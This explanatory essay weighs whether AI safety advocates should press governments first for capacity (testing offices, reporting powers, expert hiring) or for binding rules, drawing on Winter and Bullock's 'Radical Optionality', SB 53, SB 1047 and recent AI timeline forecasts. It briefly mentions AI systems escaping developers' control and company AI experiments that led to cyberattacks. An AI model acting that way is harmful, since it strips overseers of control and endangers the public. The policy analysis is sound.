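# Government capacity versus binding rules as a priority for AI safety advocates

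## What are advocates choosing between?

AI safety advocates are organisations and individuals who want governments to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Their concerns include AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and AI systems that escape their developers' control. Most of their proposals are about frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Advocates work by persuading legislators and officials. Their political capital is limited, and consists of money, staff time, access, credibility and the goodwill of particular legislators.

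Advocates can ask governments for capacity or for substantive rules. Capacity is a government's standing ability to understand and act on AI, which includes offices, powers to gather information, technical staff and the money to pay for them. A substantive rule is a binding requirement on how a developer must build, test, secure or release an AI system, or a ban on building or releasing one. Advocates disagree about which to ask for first. Some of the disagreement is about how soon the dangers will arrive. Much of it is about politics: whether an office is easier to win than a rule, and whether later governments can more easily weaken it by cutting its funding.

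### Capacity and substantive rules

Offices are the most visible part of government capacity, and three matter most. The US centre is a small body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has been renamed twice. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates models for national security risks, according to its official web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models, some of them before release. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's 2024 AI Act.

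An office also needs information, and it matters a great deal whether it can legally require that information or only request it. *Foundations for the future* (Stix, 2021), a paper on designing AI institutions, distinguishes an investigator that depends on public documents and the goodwill of the body it is investigating from one with a legal right to internal records. The US centre is mostly the first kind, since developers can decline its agreements.

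The third part is technical hiring. Stix divides an institution's capacity into technical infrastructure, such as computing power and testing facilities, and the people who can use it. A government without either has to rely on what companies say the technology can do. Specialists are hard to recruit. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay that argues for building capacity while holding off on heavier regulation, Winter and Bullock (2026) point out that private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude. Proposals for special hiring authority would therefore let an agency recruit and pay specialists outside the ordinary civil-service rules.

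Substantive rules come in roughly four forms:

- Mandatory testing would oblige a developer to check a model for specified dangerous capabilities.
- Security standards would oblige it to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run, to a set level.
- Release conditions would keep a model off the market until it had met some test or a regulator had agreed.
- A ban would prohibit a class of development outright, permanently or until some condition is met.

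A proposal's subject does not determine which kind it is. For example, an advocate's website might list all three of these proposals under "AI security". Winter and Bullock want the federal government to write voluntary security standards and perhaps make compliance a condition of federal grants and contracts. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proposes a legal requirement that developers document their security measures at a high level. A substantive rule would require the measures themselves.

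| Proposal | What the law would do | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Testing institute | Create or fund an office that evaluates models, usually with the developer's consent | Capacity |
| Special hiring authority | Let an agency recruit and pay specialists outside ordinary rules | Capacity |
| Incident reporting | Oblige developers to tell an agency about serious failures | Disclosure duty, on the capacity side |
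| Published safety frameworks | Oblige developers to publish how they assess and limit dangers | Disclosure duty, closer to a rule if the law also penalises false claims of compliance |
| Third-party audits | Oblige developers to let outsiders check their safety plans and whether they follow them | Between a disclosure duty and a substantive rule |
| Licensing | Forbid development or release without official permission | Substantive rule, which needs a capable office to run it |
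| Moratorium | Forbid a class of development for a period | Substantive rule |

### Why disclosure duties fall in the middle

A disclosure duty is a legal duty to publish information (transparency) or give it to an agency (reporting). It binds developers the way a rule does and also leaves the government better informed, as a new office would.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, has elements of both government capacity and binding rules. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* lists its main duties: developers must publish a safety framework, review it yearly, publish a report on each new frontier model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from internally used models every three months. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* explains that they must also report critical safety incidents to that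 office within fifteen days, or within twenty-four hours if there is an imminent public threat. None of these duties specifies how safe a model must be. SB 53 also forbids developers to lie about whether they comply with their own frameworks, which gives their published promises some legal weight, though a company can still write an undemanding framework.

The EU has a comparable duty. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU AI Office without undue delay, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. How much they report depends on what counts as a serious incident, and the paper finds the scope of the duty legally uncertain.

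Scholars classify transparency and reporting requirements differently. Winter and Bullock call them "information-gathering authorities" and make them a top priority for building capacity. They distinguish them from substantive regulation, which they would mostly postpone. Casper and colleagues instead separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. They compare this to food law, where banning an ingredient is substantive and requiring a nutrition label is process. Compulsory risk assessments by an independent third party also count as process regulation, even though they could oblige a company to commission work it would otherwise skip. Their list of fifteen process measures includes both government AI institutes and obligations such as registration, risk assessments and incident reporting.

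Whether capacity or rules look easier to win can depend on how disclosure laws are classified. Winter and Bullock observe that most of the significant AI safety legislation enacted so far consists mainly of transparency or reporting requirements, and they cite SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU AI Act. If these laws count as capacity, then capacity has a strong legislative record, and the remaining rules are mostly licensing schemes and moratoriums that no legislature has come close to passing. If they count as rules, then legislatures in California, New York and Brussels have already bound frontier developers by law, while the US centre still runs on a small yearly budget. A claim that capacity is easier to win is therefore hard to assess unless its author says which category includes disclosure requirements. It is safer to treat them as a separate category.

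A duty to report gives an agency a right to information, but the agency still needs people to read the reports. Winter and Bullock doubt that state governments generally have the means to handle detailed confidential disclosures securely, so they would leave reporting to the federal government and accept state transparency laws as a second best. Governments just as commonly have capacity without rules. When Casper and colleagues scored seven jurisdictions against their fifteen measures in February 2025, before SB 53, they credited Canada and the United Kingdom with an AI institute and none of the other fourteen measures.

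### From a bill to a working programme

In the United States, a programme still has to get through several stages after Congress votes for it, and opponents, budget committees or neglect can stop it at any of them.

In theory, Congress authorizes a programme before funding it. An authorization is a law that creates or permits a programme. It can set up an office, give it duties and name a sum of money, but the money itself comes from an appropriation, a separate law that Congress normally passes each year. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno 2023), a guide for members of Congress, explains that Congress may appropriate less than the named sum, or nothing, even where the authorizing law says "not less than". The named sum does act as a ceiling, because House rules treat any appropriation above it as unauthorized and so open to objection.

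Congress can also fund something before any statute specifically authorizes it, and the appropriation then serves as its own legal authority while the money lasts. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the US centre for fiscal 2026, before the centre had a statute of its own. In June 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to write the centre into law. If enacted, the bill would mean that the executive could not lawfully abolish the centre alone.

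The committee backed the bill unanimously but left its funding and the size of its technical staff unsettled. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He did the same with an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more money but did not want to endanger the bill's progress. The bill still needed a House floor vote, Senate passage and the president's signature, and any appropriation would be another fight after that.

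An office then needs a head and staff. Congress can create a post, but it cannot make the executive fill it quickly or well. ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the US centre had no permanent leader in November 2026. Its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Rulemaking follows where Congress has told an agency to fill in the details of a binding requirement. Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* sets out the usual course:

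1. The agency publishes a proposed rule and typically gives the public at least 30 days to comment.
2. It reviews the comments and may change the text.
3. If the rule is "significant", a White House office reviews it before publication, both as a proposal and in final form, and checks that it fits the president's policies.
4. The agency publishes the final rule, which generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later.

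After an agency issues a rule, a court can strike it down, for instance because the agency acted arbitrarily or exceeded its powers, and Congress can overturn it through a fast-track procedure. Agencies also abandon some rules before finalizing them. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their safety test results and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send roughly one email every few months. The department abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

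The last stage is enforcement, which requires investigators, lawyers and penalties large enough to deter violations. Congress can forbid an agency to spend any of its funds on writing or enforcing a particular rule, in which case the rule remains law but nobody enforces it. A substantive rule therefore depends on appropriations too, though less visibly than an office does.

Government capacity and binding rules face different obstacles. Voluntary guidelines, personnel matters, grants and contracts are exempt from the notice-and-comment procedure, so a testing office can do most of its work without making a formal rule, but it must compete for funding every year. A state law can bind developers without waiting for an agency to write their obligations. California's SB 53, for example, puts its main duties in the statute itself and leaves penalties to the state's attorney general.

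An advocacy group has to persuade different people at each stage: the committee that writes the authorization, the appropriators, the White House, the agency's lawyers, and sometimes a judge. A group that ends its campaign when the authorization passes has won permission and a spending ceiling, but not the funding itself.

### When the two priorities compete

Advocates often don't have to choose. Endorsing a bill takes only a statement and a signature, so a group that mainly wants a moratorium gives up very little by also backing a disclosure law, as long as no stronger bill is competing for the same votes.

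Getting a bill written and passed takes time and expertise. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists three organisations as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. In California, a bill's sources are the groups that bring the proposal to a legislator and work to get it passed. They help draft the bill, answer objections and keep working on the text as it changes. The Assembly was still amending SB 53 in September 2025. Few people can draft a statute and also understand how developers train and test models, and a lobbyist who spends a session on one bill has little time for others.

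A sponsor's attention is scarce in the same way. In June 2026 Obernolte was carrying the bill for the US centre and another for a national AI research computing resource, and leading work on a draft federal framework for AI. An advocate who also wanted a testing mandate would have been adding to that workload. Extra requests can also put a bill at risk. At the same committee meeting Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said that the majority had threatened to pull a bill on data centres' energy and water use if she even offered her amendment to it.

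Legislative time is also limited. By Winter and Bullock's count, Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Legislators therefore often attach small measures to must-pass bills, such as annual spending bills, which they cannot easily let fail. These bills have room for few additions, and other interests compete for that room. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation put it into a large budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

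Winter and Bullock advise people who favour stricter measures to support capacity-building anyway while continuing to campaign for more. This advice is easy to accept for endorsements, but it is less help to a group with one lobbyist in Washington, who can work seriously on perhaps one bill this year. The two priorities compete less when they are pursued at different levels of government, since a campaign in Sacramento does not use up a congressman's time, although both campaigns may draw on the same donors.

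Advocates face the sharpest conflict when a single bill would build government capacity but remove binding rules. Obernolte's draft framework, which he led with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would establish the US centre in statute and add provisions on frontier model safety. It would also preempt many state AI laws for three years, meaning that federal law would displace them (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Advocates who want the centre in statute would have to decide how many state rules they were willing to lose for that period.

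## What is the case for building capacity first?

*Radical Optionality*, an April 2026 essay by Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, makes the fullest recent case for putting capacity first. They want governments to postpone most substantive rules and spend very heavily on preparing to write them.

### Four assumptions and a conclusion

Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions:

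1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years. They mean AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody can say with confidence what such systems will be able to do, what their benefits and risks will be, or how best to get the benefits while limiting the risks.
3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will need some government oversight eventually.
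4. Building institutions that can provide this oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

They leave others to defend the first assumption. Bullock (2026), restating the argument in July, asks readers to grant only that it could come true within about fifteen years. The third assumption rests on a comparison with nuclear technology. Someone can think governments overregulated nuclear power stations and still not want private citizens to buy nuclear weapons.

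The fourth assumption matters most for the choice between capacity and rules. An agency has to recruit scarce specialists, set up secure ways to test models and share information, and obtain adaptable legal powers. Winter and Bullock expect that a government which starts only when the danger is unmistakable will miss its chance to respond proportionately, and will then regulate harshly or incompetently. They give no figures for how long an office takes to become competent. If transformative systems are two years away and a competent office takes four years to build, an office started now would also be late. A statute that states developers' duties in its own text, as California's SB 53 does, can bind them sooner.

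Winter and Bullock also claim that early rules tend to fit badly and are hard to change afterwards. Their example of a bad fit is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress wrote to deal with home taping. The personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. They also blame the overregulation of nuclear power for hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution that cheap nuclear energy could have prevented. Only failures like the nuclear one are a strong reason not to legislate, because those rules blocked something valuable, while the taping law mostly failed to cover what came next. A few chosen cases also can't show how often early regulation goes wrong. In their footnotes, Winter and Bullock credit a binding treaty, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, with reversing the damage to the ozone layer.

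They conclude that governments should spend an "almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparation. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, the remaining 5% would justify its cost a thousand times over. A $100 million programme with a 5% chance of success breaks even if success is worth $2 billion. It repays its cost a thousand times over if success is worth $2 trillion, which is not an absurd figure for something on the scale of the industrial revolution.

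The same arithmetic supports any measure with a positive expected effect, including a binding safety rule. Winter and Bullock set most such rules aside for a separate reason, which is that they might slow innovation or make matters worse. An advocacy group with limited political capital also needs to rank good measures against each other, and the arithmetic doesn't provide a ranking.

### Option value

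Option value is the value of keeping a choice open when you expect to know more later and cannot easily undo a wrong decision. In regulation, the usual argument is that a legislature should avoid locking in a rule while it is still learning about the technology. A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. Let *p* be the chance that a rule written today turns out to fit, *B* the benefit of a rule that fits, and *L* the loss from a rule that doesn't fit and that nobody repeals. Let *D* be the harm that occurs while the government waits, and *C* the cost of preparing. Acting now is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Waiting is worth *B* − *D* − *C*, provided that the government learns enough to write the right rule and then passes it. Waiting is therefore better when

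(1 − *p*)(*B* + *L*) > *D* + *C*.

Winter and Bullock think *p* is low and *L* is high, and they treat *C* as trivial. They say less about *D*. If, for illustration, *p* is one half, *B* is 10 and *L* is 4, the left side is 7, and waiting is worthwhile only if the harm in the meantime and the cost of preparing total less than 7.

Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that *D* could be enormous. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) also wants governments to preserve their options, but he means the ability to restrain AI development, which weakens over time. He lists fifteen ways governments could lose this ability and rates five as almost impossible to reverse. One of the five is training a catastrophically dangerous model at all, because a developer cannot prove to other states that it has deleted every copy.

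Barnett, like Winter and Bullock, recommends mandatory reporting and whistleblower protection. Barnett also recommends tamper-resistant location tracking on new AI chips and limits on direct chip sales to small buyers, which would bind companies now. Option value therefore does not, in general, favour building government capacity over making rules. Winter and Bullock worry most about bad laws that nobody can repeal, while Barnett's main concern is irreversible technical developments.

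The calculation also assumes that the government can act once it has learned enough. Winter and Bullock give a reason to doubt this in their argument against a broad federal ban on state AI laws. They point out that Congress passes so few laws that it would be unlikely to reverse such a ban or soon follow it with substantial AI legislation of its own. Congress would face the same difficulty if it put off safety rules. If the chance of Congress acting in time were 60%, the average benefit from waiting in the example would fall from 10 to 6, and waiting would be worthwhile only if the harm and the cost of preparation added up to less than 3.

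### What governments would build

Winter and Bullock would begin with transparency and reporting laws. Transparency laws let academics and civil society examine what developers publish. Reporting laws give an agency details that a company could not publish without revealing trade secrets or endangering the public. An agency that starts collecting reports now also gets practice in handling sensitive material before the stakes rise. Winter and Bullock would then add audits by independent or government auditors. An auditor who can find a safety plan inadequate has to apply some standard, so audits of this kind are close to a substantive rule. Winter and Bullock accept that audits burden companies somewhat more than reporting does.

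Employees may know about dangers that no official report mentions. California law already protects most frontier developers' employees when they report a breach of the law. SB 53 adds protection for disclosures about catastrophic risk, but only for staff whose job is to assess, manage or address such risks. Many other employees therefore have little protection if they report something dangerous but legal. Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Releasing a similar model to the public without warning would probably have been legal. Winter and Bullock support the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from Iowa senator Chuck Grassley, which would protect people who tell the government about "substantial and specific" dangers to public safety or national security, much as federal law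 already protects railway workers who report hazardous conditions.

OpenAI, Anthropic and the Trump administration support government testing of models, but Winter and Bullock observe that nobody treated a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal for a federal evaluation programme as likely to pass. Winter and Bullock would start by writing the US centre into law and funding it properly. An interview about their essay (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026, in *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*) covered how a well-funded American testing body would evaluate models, set standards and help write cybersecurity conditions into government contracts.

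Winter and Bullock consider hiring the most important part of capacity. They want governments to employ more specialists than their current work requires, so that the staff are already there if an emergency comes. One proposal is a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom the US government could call in. For the EU they suggest faster hiring and less pressure to balance the nationalities of staff.

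They propose writing binding requirements with flexible rules and definitions. They suggest conditional rules, often called if-then commitments, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. They also suggest rules that require a developer to reduce a risk but let it choose how. They would usually have agencies decide which models a law covers, because an agency can revise a definition faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

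### SB 1047 and the $100 million threshold

Winter and Bullock's main example of a badly fitting definition comes from California's SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety requirements only on developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed it in the summer of 2024, but the governor vetoed it. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, then a state-of-the-art reasoning model. DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for its base model. Had SB 1047 become law, a leading model could have escaped regulation, and closing the gap would have required new legislation.

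The comparison slightly overstates the problem. The $6 million figure covers one training run and leaves out the earlier experiments and the further training that turned the base model into R1. The threshold would also still have covered any model that cost more than $100 million. Whether DeepSeek made the threshold obsolete depends on the threshold's purpose. It would still have separated big spenders from startups, but it would have become a poor guide to which models were the most capable.

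Other fixed thresholds will probably age just as badly. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three to sixty each year. If the price of computing stayed constant, the cost of reaching that level would fall seventeenfold in about two and a half years at the slower rate and about eight months at the faster one.

That is a good reason to let an agency set the threshold, as Winter and Bullock conclude, but a much weaker reason to postpone the safety requirements themselves. California could have enacted the same requirements and told an agency to update the threshold every year. Earlier versions of SB 1047 left the definition easier to update, and Winter and Bullock think lawmakers probably added the cost threshold to reassure startups and others. A transparency law such as SB 53 also has to define which developers it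 covers. If DeepSeek's cheap training run were a reason not to legislate early, it would also count against SB 53, which Winter and Bullock support.

An agency needs staff who understand how companies train models to update a threshold well, so the example supports building capacity, but alongside a rule. Delegation also has limits. The EU AI Act gives the EU AI Office wide discretion over which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk, but the office cannot change the fact that the Act regulates models and not the companies that make them. Winter and Bullock report that it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one, with its own full set of obligations.

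Some definitions are harder to settle than a numerical threshold. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) discusses proposals to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces further improvements. Lorica, who is cautious about new regulation, asks whether the pause would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results. An agency could not answer these questions by revising a number once a year. The case for learning before legislating is stronger here than it was for SB 1047, although an expert office could start work on Lorica's questions now.

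### Monitoring, and policy that generates evidence

People were arguing for government capacity well before the current dispute over timing. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments systematically measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society, and repeat the measurements over time so that officials notice changes early. It argued that governments should do much of this work themselves, because an in-house team would answer the questions policymakers had and could advise other parts of government.

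One of their examples involves NIST, the agency that now houses the US centre. In 2018 the Gender Shades project, which used a dataset and methods built on NIST's earlier work, found that several companies' computer vision systems worked less consistently for people of some genders and skin types. The following year NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems, found significant demographic differences, and published about 1,200 pages of further technical analysis. Government expertise helped outsiders find the problem and then allowed NIST to measure it across much of the industry.

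Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without such monitoring, AI would surprise policymakers, who would respond with hurried, poorly informed laws. Winter and Bullock similarly feared that government would act late and clumsily. But Whittlestone and Clark presented monitoring partly as a way to regulate faster and check whether companies were complying, so their case does not depend on rules coming later.

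They wanted governments to examine AI products with no more access to company information than an ordinary customer would have, and that part of their proposal is now out of date. In the summer of 2026, models that no customer could yet use caused serious incidents. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) reports that badly designed experiments at AI companies led to cyberattacks on the company Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. A government that examined only released products would have had no warning, which strengthens the case for compulsory reporting about internal models.

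The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned from a group of experts after vetoing SB 1047, makes a related argument for policy that generates evidence. Under this approach, developers would disclose more about their models, outsiders would assess the models, whistleblowers would have protection, and companies would report harmful incidents. These measures all impose duties immediately, so a legislature can act on them while it is still unsure which safety requirements would work. SB 53 contains versions of several of them.

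Casper and colleagues object that a demand for evidence can delay action. Policy that generates evidence partly addresses this objection because it starts at once, but it leaves open how much evidence would be enough. It also produces evidence mainly about what a law requires companies to record, and someone in government has to be able to judge whether the companies' accounts are accurate.

### Could governments misuse what they build?

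Winter and Bullock reply to four objections, three of which concern the misuse of power. One is that regulators who can intervene will look for reasons to, perhaps too early. Winter and Bullock admit that they can't rule this out. They would rely on oversight by elected politicians, and they argue that the measures they propose, such as hiring and evaluations, are not the sort of weighty powers that governments abuse. Their list of these measures leaves out their proposals for conditional rules and agency-made definitions, the items that could let an agency extend its reach without a new statute. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, agrees with all of the essay's recommendations but doubts this reply. Clark writes that a sufficiently motivated government can turn an authority into something much more forceful than its drafters intended.

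A related objection concerns democratic legitimacy. Agencies can update rules quickly if Congress delegates power to them and lets them skip public comment, but the public then has less say. Recent Supreme Court decisions have also limited how much Congress can delegate. Winter and Bullock answer that governments must strike a balance, and that an unprepared government might do something far less democratic in a crisis, such as taking over AI development in a secret national project. The comparison is fair, but it does not help a legislature decide how much power to delegate when there is no crisis.

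The most serious of these objections is that a government could use its new capacity to entrench itself and punish opponents. Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers off their list because of this risk. Their example is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War over restrictions on how AI could be used, which Mounk recounts in an interview with the policy analyst Dean Ball. To them, the government appeared to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. It took or threatened actions that included shutting the company out of defence supply chains and forcing it to modify a model. Winter and Bullock add that a government might need to do the same things in a real emergency.

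Their first answer is that legislation could require officials to use only AI systems that reliably refuse to carry out illegal orders. They also argue that some kinds of capacity help a government protect its citizens without equally helping it threaten them. This second answer is plausible for incident reports and whistleblower protections but less convincing for testing and monitoring. Whittlestone and Clark suggested that governments track progress in software that recognises a pedestrian across several cameras or identifies a speaker's voice, and said that such information might give a government a strategic advantage. Similarly, a team that can judge how well a model finds software vulnerabilities also knows how useful the model would be in an attack.

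Oversight is a weaker safeguard here because Winter and Bullock rely partly on the White House to provide it, and the White House may be the source of the abuse. A reader who replied to Bullock's article on AI Frontiers raised a similar concern about expertise. The Supreme Court had ruled on June 29, 2026 that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and the reader thought this would make it very difficult to build expert staff there.

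The risk that government will abuse its power is a stronger argument against licensing than against a testing office. An official who can refuse a licence can stop a company from operating, while an evaluator with no power over releases can do little more than embarrass it. Advocates who fear such abuse therefore have some reason to prefer building capacity, provided that the law keeps the office's powers narrow.

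### Private governance and the interests of industry

The fourth objection is that private bodies could govern AI better than governments. Ball proposes that AI governance depend on private mechanisms at least as much as on public law, and Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose a market of competing private regulators. Winter and Bullock reply that both schemes need a skilled government office to decide which private regulators are qualified. They add that a group of companies could write excellent standards and still have no way to force a member to follow them.

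This is the most persuasive of their four replies, but it also counts against relying on voluntary standards, which Winter and Bullock propose for securing AI models against theft. Tying those standards to government contracts would put little pressure on a developer that could do without the contracts. Winter and Bullock themselves call it a recipe for disaster to trust companies with a purely voluntary standard when billions of dollars are at stake.

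Another complaint, discussed in the Future of Life Institute's May 2026 podcast interview with Bullock, *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, is that the position is convenient for AI companies. The complaint has some basis. Winter and Bullock choose measures partly because they cost developers very little, and they report that the companies affected by the Biden administration's abandoned reporting rule did not oppose the basic idea. Clark, who endorses every recommendation in the essay, works at Anthropic. Bullock argues that capacity could benefit companies too, since if the public demands regulation, as it may one day, they would prefer a government that can regulate competently.

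A policy that suits industry can still be good, and wide support may help it pass. The larger problem is that a government can avoid early regulation by doing nothing, but to build capacity it must find money and staff every year. If it follows only the advice to hold off on regulating, developers get the lightly regulated market that Winter and Bullock reject. Advocates who tell legislators to wait on rules therefore risk helping to delay the rules without getting the office.

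### When should the waiting end?

Ball thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within twenty years, but told Robert Wiblin that democratic government is "meant to be reactive". Winter and Bullock also want governments to react to events where they can, but they think a government has to prepare to react well. They say substantive regulation could become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and serious risks to public safety are appearing. They don't say what would show that this point has arrived.

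MacCarthy and Beier call for legal measures to ensure that companies develop and test AI models safely. They cite a report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their experiments went wrong. They also want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientifically based research protocols. A government without technical staff could hardly do that, so even their strong argument for binding rules is partly an argument for building capacity.

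Another reader of Bullock's article on AI Frontiers thought that deciding when to use the option was harder than building it. Barnett goes further and argues that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it, because nobody knows how to measure the relevant thresholds. He therefore recommends acting early. Winter and Bullock's if-then commitments offer another way to deal with the problem. A legislature could specify now which test result or incident would bring a rule into force, which would give the testing office a definite question to answer. However, the legislature would have to agree on the trigger while it still knew fairly little about the technology.

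## What is the case for binding rules first?

Most people who would put binding rules first also want governments to have expert offices. But they worry that an office set up now may not lead to a rule before the danger arrives, and that it may have no power to stop what it finds until a legislature passes one. They also worry that small measures use up effort that a stronger law needs, and they say other industries have used calls to "learn first" to avoid regulation.

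### Will there be enough time?

Waiting to set binding rules makes sense only if a government can learn, legislate and enforce before the worst happens. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply cut its estimate of how much time remains.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human research team without any AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

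Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that help from AI is making progress 1.7 times faster. In August, even using their most aggressive model, they had estimated less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

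They then projected the trend forward in several ways. Extrapolating the employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives a date of mid-2028 for a superhuman AI researcher. A simple extrapolation of AI's "research taste", roughly its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, gives July or September 2027. Their full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate.

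If the forecast is right, a campaign for capacity has about thirteen months to win an office, get it funded, hire specialists, work out which rule to write, and pass it. By June 2026 the bill to write the US centre into law had cleared one House committee. Lifland and colleagues conclude that companies should pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Drafting a pause takes less technical knowledge than drafting a safety standard, although legislators would still have to define what developers must stop doing.

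Short timelines are also a reason to back laws that are already drafted. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, defended New York's RAISE Act on this ground in June 2025, when no American law dealt with catastrophic AI risk. The bill would have required the largest developers to publish a safety plan and take "appropriate" precautions against disasters that killed more than 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage. Its critics wanted a clearer federal law. Salib replied that every law has some vague terms and a limited enforcement budget, that Congress was not offering anything better, and that four years is "an eternity in the world of AI". New York enacted the RAISE Act, but it consists mainly of transparency and reporting requirements. By Salib's reasoning, advocates should back whichever useful law a legislature will pass soonest, which may not be a substantive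 rule.

The best reply to the forecasts is Tadepalli's *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). Tadepalli had at first largely endorsed METR's findings. METR measured progress in AI research. People who expect slower progress often accept that AI will automate that research, but think the next step will take longer because AI needs data from other fields that it can't generate by itself. Tadepalli also doubts that AI assistance explains most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments, and a company whose researchers had become more productive would probably give them more computing power for experiments.

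The measurements are uncertain too. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported that AI made them up to twelve times faster. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest models, and Tadepalli calculates that their answers imply a speed-up of about 1.3 times. METR's estimate of the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

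The group's view has changed a lot in a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. A forecast that has changed this quickly could change back. However, Todd (2026) compared predictions with eighteen months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that most forecasters had underestimated progress. AI company leaders were the main exception, and they were only slightly too optimistic.

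The argument for rules first depends on the danger arriving before an office could produce a rule, not on the 2027 date being right. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 2030. Even that would be a tight schedule for an agency that has yet to hire most of its staff.

But a short timeline also counts against new rules. If the danger is a year away, a licensing bill that nobody has introduced will probably come too late, as would a new office, and governments will have to rely on the staff and legal powers they already have. The argument from time is strongest if the danger is perhaps three to six years away, because a campaign for a rule could then succeed in time, while a campaign for an office that later recommends a rule might not.

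### Finding a danger without the power to stop it

If the US centre tested a new model and found that it would greatly help someone attack a power grid, it could not order the developer to delay the release. It could warn the company and the White House, but it might not be able to warn the public, since ABC News reported in November 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

The federal government's main policy on testing leaves this gap open. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no licensing power, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The president would have needed statutory authority to require approval before release, as an analysis in Just Security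 points out. Only Congress can supply that authority if existing statutes don't.

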